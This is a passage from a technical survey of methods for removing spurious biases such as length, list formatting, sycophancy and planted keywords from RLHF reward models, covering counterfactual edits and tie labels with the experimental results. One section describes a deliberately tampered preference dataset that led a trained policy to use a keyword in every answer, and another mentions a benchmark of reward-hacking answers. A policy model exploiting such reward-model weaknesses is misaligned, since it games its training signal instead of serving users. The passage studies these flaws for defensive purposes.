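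This is good evidence against the two-rule solution. The planted prefix appeared only on winners in the original pairs, so a model that learned a separate rule for on-topic answers would have kept rewarding it. But the prefix is easier to correct for than real length bias in one respect. The researchers placed it at random, so the model loses no information about quality by ignoring it, while a longer answer may be longer because it contains something useful.

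Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests one way the lesson could carry over. They also had a language model rewrite the chosen answers to be longer or more flattering while keeping the factual content the same. The original matched its prompt better than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases, so padding apparently makes an answer less specific to its question. A reward model trained to check whether an answer matches its prompt might therefore learn to give padded answers lower scores without judging correctness any better. That would fit RRM's pattern of much shorter answers and mixed results on reasoning, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

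Srivastava and colleagues' results also fit this account. RRM and the ordinary model agreed with the preference labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs about equally often (75.20% and 74.55% for the pairwise versions), but RRM was less sensitive to surface changes. On reWordBench, where the test answers contain harmless changes such as paraphrases or irrelevant text, RRM's accuracy was 64.68%, compared with 59.97% for the ordinary model.

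### When the better answers share a surface feature

RRM faces a harder test when a surface feature and quality almost always occur together, which is the situation its causal argument starts from. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such a case by training a policy to write either helpful, safe answers that keep mentioning the word "AI" or poor answers that don't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

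When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to reward the word itself.

Hahm and colleagues trained several reward models on this data, including RRM, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of similar answers, one with the keyword and one without. The ordinary reward model preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs, and RRM did so in 62.6%. RRM did better than models trained with two other methods for robust reward modeling, which preferred the keyword answer in 87.0% and 96.8% of pairs. RRM was still far from unbiased, since four reward models trained on other data preferred the keyword answer in only 12.9% to 30.3% of the same pairs.

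The keyword still predicted the winner in the augmented data, which helps explain the remaining bias. It appeared only in the chosen answer in 10.32% of examples and only in the rejected answer in 4.11%. Adding mismatched answers had reduced this imbalance from about 340 to 1 in the original pairs to 2.5 to 1.

Reinforcement learning then amplified the remaining bias. The policy initially used the keyword in 19% of its answers. PPO with the ordinary reward model raised this to 100%, and PPO with RRM raised it to as much as 67%. The policy trained with RRM also improved less in quality. It won at most 70% of comparisons with the starting policy, while a policy trained with one of the other robust methods won more than 90% once nearly all its answers contained the keyword. Hahm and colleagues conclude that RRM trades quality for lower bias in this setting.

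The best-of-N results are weaker evidence against RRM. The share of selected answers containing the keyword rose with N for every reward model, including the four trained on other data. This policy's answers with the keyword were better than those without it, so even a reward model that penalized the word could have selected them for their quality.

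## Rewriting answers so that only the surface or only the content changes

A mismatched answer differs from an on-topic one in many ways. Developers can instead edit a single answer to change one property and as little else as possible. The original and edited versions form a counterfactual pair. The edit can either change the surface and keep the content, or damage the content and keep the surface.

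### Two edits of one answer

Suppose the prompt asks why people see lightning before they hear thunder. The original answer has 15 words: "Light travels almost a million times faster than sound, so the flash reaches you first."

| Edit | New version | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, same content | "That's a great question! The reason comes down to speed. Light travels almost a million times faster than sound, which means that light is much quicker than sound. So the flash reaches you first, and the thunder reaches you after the flash." | 42 | Tie, or the original wins |
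| Same length, false content | "The lightning strikes several seconds before the thunder forms, so the flash reaches you first." | 15 | The original wins |

In the linear model described earlier, the padded version changes length (x2) and leaves quality (x1) alone, while the false version does the reverse. In ordinary preference pairs, one rarely changes without the other. Tied pairs alone would not be enough, because a reward model could satisfy all of them by giving every answer the same score. The pairs with damaged content rule out that solution.

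Labeling the padded version requires deciding whether wasting the reader's time is a fault. If it is, the label should favor the original. Otherwise, the two answers are equally good.

### Matching the lengths and relabeling the pair

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) uses both kinds of edit. To change length, GPT-4o-mini adds or removes filler sentences, redundant phrases and repetition, paraphrases the text, or changes its format. To change content, it leaves out details, replaces facts, adds examples, or turns figurative language into literal statements. Two answers count as equally long if they fall into the same one of five length bins. The middle bin runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one answer in it can be twice as long as another.

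The team started with 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 945,000 edited versions for a sample of 50,000 pairs. The labels come from a reward model rather than from people:

1. The team discards the dataset's label and scores both answers with a reward model. Suppose it gives the long answer A 1.8 and the short answer B 1.2.
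2. It scores several new comparisons in which one answer has been rewritten to match the length of the other. A version of A cut to B's length might get 0.9, which reverses the preference.
3. If more than half of the comparisons reverse the preference, the team marks the pair as length-biased. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%.
4. For the marked pairs, it keeps the reversed comparisons as training data, here with B beating the shortened A. It also adds pairs in which an original answer beats its version with changed content.

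This produced 412,286 training pairs. A reversal is good evidence that the reward model's original choice was due to length, but it doesn't establish that B is the better answer. The dataset's label had favored the longer answer in every sampled pair, so the new labels can replace correct ones. Their accuracy depends on how well the scoring model judges answers of equal length. Kim and colleagues name OpenLLaMA-3B as that model, and the baseline reward model built on it picks the right answer on RewardBench 48.6% of the time, which is about chance.

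Some of the content labels are also doubtful. In one published example, the original answer is about a singer's albums, and the "elaborated" version adds the titles of hit songs from two of the albums. The titles are correct and arguably improve the answer, but the method would still label this version as the losing one.

A classifier checks whether each edit kept or changed the content as intended. It was trained on those same edits, with the type of edit as the label, so it would accept a mistake that GPT-4o-mini made consistently. It removed only about 1% of the edits.

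The next table compares the baseline reward model with the same model after full fine-tuning on the new pairs. The last row covers pairs where users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing answers, preferred the answer that was shorter by at least two length bins.

| Test | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
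| RewardBench, Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Shorter answer preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Every figure in the second column is within three points of 50%, which is what a model choosing at random would score. The fine-tuned model has clearly lost most of its preference for long answers. Kim and colleagues read the column as more balanced performance, but these tests give little evidence that the model learned to judge content instead.

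The results from policy training were more favorable. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, a policy trained with the baseline reward model won 28.5% of comparisons, and one trained with the fine-tuned model won 32.6%. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 19.0% and 37.2%. The average answer length was 2,048 for the first policy and 1,118 for the second. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with the team's version of ODIN wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3%. The fine-tuned reward model must therefore have given some useful guidance on the policy's own answers, which is hard to reconcile with the reward model's results on RewardBench.

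### Making the biased version lose

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) add an unwanted feature to the rejected answer in an existing pair and keep the pair's label, so they don't need a reward model to supply one. They cover five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In the thunder example, the original answer could be paired with a padded version of the false one. The label would stay correct because the original was already the better answer.

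The team first measured how often four reward models preferred a version with more of a feature to one with less, a rate they called the skew. They compared it with human preferences, using the majority of three judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They then had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. Joint training used 1,500 pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness.

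| Feature | Skew before | Skew after joint training | Drop in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 3.6 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 15.1 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | 17.9 points |

People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. Joint training therefore closed more than half of the gap for length and nearly all of it for jargon, but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

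The last column shows that the reward models' disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.6 percentage points, although they chose the longer version about 15 points less often. If all the changed verdicts went from the longer version to the shorter one, about nine in every 100 verdicts changed to match the human majority and six changed to contradict it. For vagueness, the same calculation gives about 20 changes toward the majority and two against it. The training seems to have taught the models to penalize length in general more than to identify unnecessary length. In the separate training for length alone, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

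Separate training slightly increased disagreement with people on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although both changes are within the margin of error. Before training, the reward models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the training over-corrected.

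### Why a loss can teach the opposite bias

A tie and a loss set different targets for the reward model. Let g be the score of the plain version minus the score of the version with the added feature, when the content is the same. If the label says that the plain version wins, the loss is −log σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows. For a tie, a common choice is

loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g),

which is lowest at g = 0. The table shows how strongly each label pushes g upward. A negative number means that it pushes g down.

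| Current gap g | Plain version wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| −0.54 (bias toward the feature) | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (bias against the feature) | 0.12 | −0.38 |

If the two answers are labeled a tie, training stops correcting the reward model once the bias is gone and reverses the correction if it goes too far. If the plain version is labeled the winner, training keeps favoring it even after the bias is gone, so other training data has to limit the correction. When the two answers also differ in quality, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the reward model can fit the label either by judging quality better or by penalizing the feature, which may be easier to detect.

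The mix of training data largely determines whether this happens. In a sample of the reward models' original training data, people chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. For every 1,000 such pairs, adding 310 in which the answer with a list loses would lower the win rate of answers with lists to 50%. Adding 1,000 would lower it to 33%, and lists would then predict a loss. The fine-tuning for list formatting used 750 edited pairs and 250 ordinary ones, so the answer with the added list lost in three quarters of the data. The fine-tuning for length used only edited pairs.

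The best training target depends on how much people dislike the feature, so a tie is not always the right label. People preferred the shorter version in about 66% of the length pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward about 0.68 points higher for the shorter version. A tie label would instead push the gap toward zero, and always labeling the shorter version as the winner would keep widening it.

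The effect of such training also depends on the reward model. Several of the recent models that Fein and colleagues tested already scored wordy math solutions too low. Training them on pairs in which the longer answer loses would probably lower those scores further.

### Finding the bias before correcting it

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a reward model's biases before creating any training pairs. It trains a language model to explain, in plain text, why the reward model might have scored one answer above another. To test an explanation, a second language model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

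For each reward model, the team samples 50 pairs and keeps descriptions that pass the test and come from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, this led to six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, formal wording
- restating the user's own details
- mentioning extra uses or topics nobody asked about
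- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o then adds one of these behaviors to a rejected answer. A separate check keeps the pair only if the chosen answer is still better and doesn't show the behavior itself. For RM-Mistral-7B, the team started with 3,000 pairs, 500 per bias, and kept 775. The team mixes these with an equal number of ordinary pairs, which should limit over-correction.

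The middle column of the next table shows a comparison model trained on the same amount of data, but only on ordinary preference pairs. The scores are accuracies on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists answers that exploit such weaknesses.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | Half edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
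| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so the edits can't be credited with all of it. On a second bias test, JudgeBiasBench, the edited pairs contributed more. FsfairX, for example, rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary pairs and to 70.4% with the mixture. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX but fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 points for Skywork.

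Some behaviors on the list of suspected biases can be useful. A forecast with a realistic margin of error is often better than one without, and repeating a user's constraints can confirm that the answer takes them into account. If these behaviors appear only in losing answers, the reward model may learn to penalize them everywhere. He et al. check each pair for quality, but the model can still learn this general rule from correctly labeled pairs.

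### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues, who trained RRM as a baseline, designed Crome to edit content rather than style. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, relevance or clarity, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model is trained to prefer the improved version to the original and the original to the worsened one.

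These edits can also change length. In the thunder example, a more useful answer might add that every three seconds of delay mean about a kilometer of distance. The improved answer is longer, so training on this pair alone could teach the reward model to score answers higher for being longer. To counter this, Crome, like RRM, also shows the same two answers with an unrelated prompt, such as how to remove a wine stain, and labels them as a tie. It does the same with the original preference pairs.

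Before training, the team keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. Crome's largest reported gains over the baselines, which may not be typical, are 5.4 points in average RewardBench accuracy, 13.18 on Safety and 7.19 on Reasoning. Crome also picked better answers in best-of-N selection on tests of general ability, safety and grade-school math.

Developers using Crome don't have to list the surface features in advance. However, a reward model trained on Crome's ties, like one trained on RRM's, may learn a rule that it applies only to off-topic answers.

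### Edits that never become preference pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to decide how much weight each original pair gets in training. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, edit the chosen answer. They remove bold type, headings and list markers, cut repeated sentences and filler, and replace flattering or overconfident phrases. They shorten the answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. For math and code, the edited answer must keep every number and most of the original tokens.

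During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. If m is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer, and m_edit its lead after an edit, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

s = average of |m − m_edit| + μ · (share of edits that reverse the preference)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Suppose that the chosen answer leads by 1.2 points with its formatting and by 0.7 without it. The change is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. If the lead turns into a deficit of 0.1, the change is 1.3 and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

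Both reward models in the table were trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In the Hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, while in the Easy part the correct one does.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
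| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

Accuracy improves most where style is misleading and barely changes where style helps. But the smaller model reaches only chance accuracy on the Hard part, so its scores still depend heavily on style.

The weights have to be recalculated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 73.1% for the full method. An untrained reward model can't be used to identify which pairs it will later learn a shortcut from. Adding the edited pairs to the training data also lowered the average over the three benchmarks, from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when the edited pairs counted for more.

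Lowering a pair's weight is a cautious remedy, because if a rule removes a useful detail by mistake, the pair loses influence but doesn't get a wrong label. One weakness is that the formula uses raw score differences, so a lead that falls from 5 points to 4 gets the minimum weight even though the reward model would still prefer the same answer by a wide margin.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, use edited text in another way, by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data has a human quality score h for each answer rather than a preference label. If r is the model's score for the answer and r′ its score for a paraphrase by Llama-3-70B, the loss is

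loss = (r − h)² + 10 · (r − r′)².

The second term ties the two versions together. The team tested the result on RewardBench and on altered versions of the same answers, using 28 kinds of change, including typos, extra quotation marks and different answer formats. The benchmark's math problems contain a shortcut, because every correct solution puts the final result in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered a leading reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

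| RewardBench category | Unchanged text, standard training | Unchanged text, paraphrase training | Altered text, standard training | Altered text, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat-Hard, the alterations lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.7. More than half of the difference between these drops comes from the paraphrase-trained model's lower accuracy on the unchanged text. On the altered text, it was still more accurate than the standard model in three of the four categories, even though most of the alterations were unlike anything in its training.

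The squared penalty also did better than adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the original scores, which left a drop of 12.9 points on Chat-Hard. The paraphrase-trained model led to better answers than the standard one, both in best-of-64 selection and in fine-tuning on the selected answers, with win rates of up to 59% before ties. However, paraphrasing mostly changes wording, so these results provide little evidence about length bias in particular.

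### What else the rewriter changes

Edits are useful only if they change just what the developer intended, and language models often change more. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and to "change *nothing* else". In their example, the short answer gives three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions a recommended 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone, and it weakens the claim by saying that people "may" benefit. A person who prefers either version could be reacting to the facts, the hedging or the length.

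He and colleagues reduce this problem by first marking the phrases that show the behavior and asking the rewriter to keep its edits close to them. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini rated removals of the behavior at 9.32 with this method and 7.97 with a direct instruction. The method made little difference when adding a behavior (9.60 versus 9.38 with the direct instruction). GPT-5-mini also did the rewriting, but GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings.

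A highly rated edit can still be flawed. In one published example, the question was why waves are always on land. The rewriter was supposed to add a request to specify the type of wave, but it also removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, and either change could be the reason.

The rewriter's own style can also bias the reward model. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote every rejected answer and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text that sounds like GPT-4o. The same risk applies to about half of Kim and colleagues' data, where the version with changed content is always the rejected answer.

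Bharadwaj and colleagues do avoid this problem in their tests. They rewrite an answer to add the feature, rewrite the result to remove it, and compare the two rewritten versions. Since GPT-4o wrote both, a reward model that had only learned to dislike its style would show no change in skew. The measured reductions must come from something else, most likely the features themselves. (The printed instruction for removing list formatting is a copy of the one for removing flattery. If the team used it as printed, the list formatting results are less reliable.)

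Having the rewriter also paraphrase the chosen answers would give the training data the same safeguard. Crome includes a partial version, because a rewritten answer is the chosen one when the edit improves it and the rejected one when the edit makes it worse. DynaCF avoids the problem by never training on the edited text.

### Features that nobody edited

Edits can cover only the features that someone chose to change. Correcting for length and lists, for example, leaves a bias toward emojis in place. When the edits change content, incomplete coverage can do harm. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear classifier, editing every causal feature removes the weight on spurious features without anyone having to identify them. If the edits miss some causal features, those lose weight too, and the classifier can do worse than one trained without edits, unless the edited features carry most of the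 causal signal.

They illustrate this with natural language inference. A text describes two children eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in a statement about them makes the statement false. A model trained only on verb edits learns to check verbs and may ignore numbers.

Joshi and He trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. The model trained on edits that only inserted words was 79.3% accurate on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But it was only 55.0% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Training on broader edits that replaced whole phrases lowered accuracy on other types of edit by at most 3.1 points, and raised it on some. When they increased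 the variety of edits while keeping the amount of data fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

Reward models could have the same problem. If every damaged answer contains a false fact, training will improve fact-checking but may reduce the weight the model gives to completeness or following instructions. The original preference pairs still reward those qualities, so the proportion of edited data matters. In a question-answering test where only 683 of 9,427 examples were edited, Joshi and He found many gains on unfamiliar edits and much smaller losses, of at most 2.6 points.

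The newer methods partly address this objection. He and colleagues search for biases instead of starting from a fixed list, although a search based on 50 pairs will miss rare ones. Crome needs no list of surface features, but it relies on the language model to identify the qualities that matter. Any quality the model misses remains unedited, which is the situation Joshi and He warn about.

Edits can also create new shortcuts. People who edit text tend to repeat the same few tricks, such as inserting "not" to reverse a statement. Joshi and He found that human-edited natural language inference data strengthened two known biases, reliance on negation words and on the number of words a sentence pair shares. A language model that follows one instruction thousands of times may well be more repetitive than people. If most of its damaged answers contain a wrong date, for example, the reward model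 may learn to give lower scores to any answer that contains a date.

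## Tied pairs: how they lower a spurious weight, and which to use

Two versions of an answer that differ only in form should get the same score, so developers can add such pairs to the training data as ties. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out how these ties affect the model's weights. Their theory is about DPO, but the same equations apply to a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

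### Two sources of spurious weight

The theory covers log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Language models are not log-linear, but the assumption turns DPO into the logistic regression on answer differences described earlier. For each pair, let c be the difference in content quality and s the difference in a surface feature such as length. The policy's margin, meaning the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, is

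m = β(wc·c + ws·s).

Here wc and ws are the weights on content and length, measured relative to the reference model, and β is the DPO constant that controls how closely the policy stays to that model. The loss is −log σ(m). For small margins, σ(m) is close to ½ + m/4, and the loss is lowest when

C·wc + X·ws = (2/β) · mean(c)

X·wc + S·ws = (2/β) · mean(s).

C and S are the averages of c² and s². X is the average of c·s, which is positive when the longer answer in a pair tends to have the better content. Solving for the weight on length gives

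ws = (2/β) · [C·mean(s) − X·mean(c)] / (C·S − X²).

Length can therefore gain a weight in two ways. If chosen answers are longer on average, mean(s) is positive and training raises ws from the first step. Even if mean(s) is zero, a correlation between length and content can give length a weight through X, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. The next table shows this for β, C and S equal to 1 and an average content difference of 0.2.

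| X | Average length difference | Weight on content | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the data is balanced by length but longer answers still tend to be better, and the leaked weight is negative. With mean(s) at zero, the second equation requires margins to be uncorrelated with length, so the policy has to penalize length to offset the better content of longer answers. Balancing the data can therefore over-correct for length.

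In the third row, the two effects cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows for exceptions such as this exact cancellation. The exception is important because it occurs when annotators judge only content, as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the policy measures content exactly. Longer answers then win only as often as their better content explains, so length gets no weight, as in the earlier linear example without noise. A spurious weight requires a departure from this case, perhaps because annotators like length for its own sake, the developer's selection of pairs distorts the averages, or the model measures content poorly.

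As in the linear example, more data from the same source does not remove the spurious weight, because the averages in the equations depend on the source. Moya and colleagues split the error in new conditions into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a part due to the changed role of the surface feature, which does not. In a simulation with 200 to 50,000 training pairs, more data slightly raised accuracy on similar pairs, but accuracy leveled off just below 50% on pairs where the surface feature's relation to the label was reversed.

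### What a coin-flip label adds

The two answers in a tie have equal content, so c = 0. They differ by d in the surface feature, and a coin flip decides which one counts as chosen, so s is equally likely to be d or −d. On average, ties add nothing to mean(c), mean(s), C or X, so they shrink all four by the same factor. This shared scaling doesn't change the solution, so ties affect it only by raising S relative to the other quantities.

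Suppose half of all pairs are ties and d² averages 5. This has the same effect as raising S from 1 to 6. In the last row of the table, the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.02, while the weight on content rises from 0.33 to 0.39. In the length-balanced row, the penalty on length shrinks from −0.27 to −0.03. Ties thus reduce spurious weight from both sources, whether it is positive or negative. They act like a ridge penalty on length alone, as noise on the length feature did in the linear example, but without corrupting any text. With several surface features, the proof needs an extra condition to rule out ties that would strengthen the spurious weights through correlations.

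*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the coin flip with a fixed label. In every tie, it labels the version in the style that usually loses as the winner, and it weights these pairs so that the average style difference across the data starts at zero. This removes the mean difference but not the leakage, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix, so the method relies on keeping the model close to its starting point.

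Moya and colleagues also tested ties outside the log-linear case. In a small neural network, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy from about 25% to 70% when the spurious correlation was reversed. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and similar details were only correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO reached 92.3% accuracy on pairs similar to the training data and 64.2% when those details favored the worse hotel. Adding ties changed these results to 92.4% and 86.7%. The paper's mixing parameter implies that about 70% of the training pairs were ties, which is a lot of extra data to construct and train on.

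### The gradient of a tie

Some ties change the model more than others. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin flip, the loss is the one given earlier for a tie label, with the margin m in place of the gap g. The slope of this loss with respect to m is ½[σ(m) − σ(−m)], which equals ½ tanh(m/2). The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. Because the content is equal, the margin is m = β·ws·d, and raising ws by one unit changes it by β·d. Multiplying the two slopes gives the gradient for the weight on the surface feature:

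gradient = (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

| Margin m | tanh(m/2) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23·β·d |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.48·β·d |

A tied pair has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, however different they look. The gradient also levels off as the margin between the two scores grows, so a margin of 4 gives a gradient only about twice as large as a margin of 1.

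These are averages over both labels. If the developer flips the coin once per tie and keeps the result, a tie with a margin of zero still pushes the weight by 0.5·β·d in a random direction. These pushes cancel out only over many ties, so even useless ties add some noise to training.

### Ranking ties

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this gradient to choose a small set of ties from a larger pool. They measure a model's reliance on surface features by the average squared contribution of those features to its margins. A tie's influence is the predicted reduction in that measure when the tie enters training with a small weight:

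influence = (β / 2N) · tanh(m/2) · alignment,

where N is the number of ordinary pairs. The alignment term describes whether the tie's push reduces overall reliance once the other training pairs have pulled back against it.

A tie can increase a model's overall reliance on surface features. Suppose a model rewards both length and lists, and a tie pairs a long plain answer with a shorter one full of lists. If the model scores the long answer higher, the tie pushes the weight on length down and the weight on lists up. Overall reliance can then grow if the ordinary pairs resist the rise in the list weight less than the fall in the length weight.

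When the total weight is small, the influences of different ties add up, so the best k ties are the k with the largest influence. At larger weights, the sum only approximates their combined effect, because the effects of similar ties partly overlap.

Calculating influence requires the gradient of every tie and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. Ranking ties by absolute margin, |m|, takes less computation, since it needs only one pass of each answer through the model and the reference model. The margin determines the tanh term directly. To predict the alignment from the margin, the team assumes that the surface differences in the pool follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the ordinary pairs. The expected influence is then proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 4 therefore has about eight times the expected influence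 of one with a margin of 1, although its tanh term is only about twice as large. The rest of the difference comes from better expected alignment.

If length is the only surface feature, the log-linear theory doesn't need the Gaussian assumption, because the margin and the influence both grow with the size of d, so ranking pairs by either one gives the same order. The assumption matters when edits change several features at once, especially in combinations that are rare in the ordinary data.

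### How many ties selection saves

To test the rankings, the team first trained a model on ordinary pairs alone and used it to score the pool, then trained a new model from the original starting point on those pairs and the selected ties. The test data reversed the link between surface features and quality. The table compares the number of ties chosen by margin with the number of randomly chosen ties that gave similar accuracy.

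| Setting | Ordinary pairs | Ties in pool | Chosen by margin | Random ties for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | more than 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 5,000 | 2,000 | 300 | more than 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | more than 750 |

In the hotel task, unlike the earlier one, the answers are complete hotel profiles. In the emoji task, the safe answer always wins, and the team inserted blue diamonds into both answers, usually more into the safe one. A tied pair consists of the safe answer and a copy of it without diamonds.

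With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data was 92.1% for selection by margin and 74.6% for random selection, compared with 30.5% without ties. On the emoji task, selection by margin reached 68.4% and random selection 59.3%. A model that had merely learned the opposite bias would also do well on reversed data, so another test used data in which the surface features carried no information. Selection by margin was still more accurate than random selection, at 92.9% versus 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% versus 77.5% on emojis.

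The margin ranking did about as well as the influence ranking in most settings and better on emojis, so calculating influence seems unnecessary here. In the log-linear model, where the researchers could compute influence exactly, influence correctly predicted whether a single tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8% of cases. A repeat with the larger Qwen3-4B gave results in the same direction, but with only one run per task.

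Ties lowered accuracy when the surface feature was still informative. On emoji data that resembled the training set, using the whole pool reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. On the hotel data, it made almost no difference.

With 100 hotel ties, adding ties through continued training of an existing model gave higher accuracy on the reversed data than including them from the start (67.3% compared with 55.9%). With all 2,000, it gave lower accuracy (80.2% compared with 95.3%). Continued training also made the model more sensitive to the edited details even as its accuracy improved, so better accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model has stopped using a surface feature.

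Selection reduces computation less than it reduces the number of ties. On hotels, using 300 ties instead of 750 shrinks the final training set only from 5,750 pairs to 5,300, and selection first requires a model trained on the 5,000 ordinary pairs, which a developer correcting a finished model already has. Selection doesn't reduce the work of writing ties either, because the whole pool must exist before it can be ranked. It could save more work in checking, if people review only the selected ties.

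### When the edit changes the content

The theory requires the two answers in a tie to have the same content. Suppose instead that they differ in content by k, so the margin becomes m = β(wc·k + ws·d). The tie now has two gradients:

gradient for content = (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · k

gradient for length = (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

The example model has β = 1, a content weight of 1 and an unwanted length weight of 0.2. Both differences in the table are the original answer's value minus the edited answer's. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so a negative push lowers the weight.

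| Edited version | k | d | Margin | Push on content weight | Push on length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, same content | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Shorter, lost a detail | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Longer, lost a detail | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

The faulty ties train the model to treat the lost detail as unimportant. The tie in the last row is worse because it also strengthens the length bias. The model can satisfy that tie by rewarding extra length enough to offset the missing detail.

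The faulty ties also have the largest margins, because the model correctly rewards the detail, so ranking by margin would select them first. The experiments don't test this risk, since swapping hotel details or deleting emojis leaves the relevant content unchanged. Length is harder to isolate, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' exercise example showed. When a tie is made by rewriting an answer to a different length, a large margin is a reason to check the edit before using the pair.

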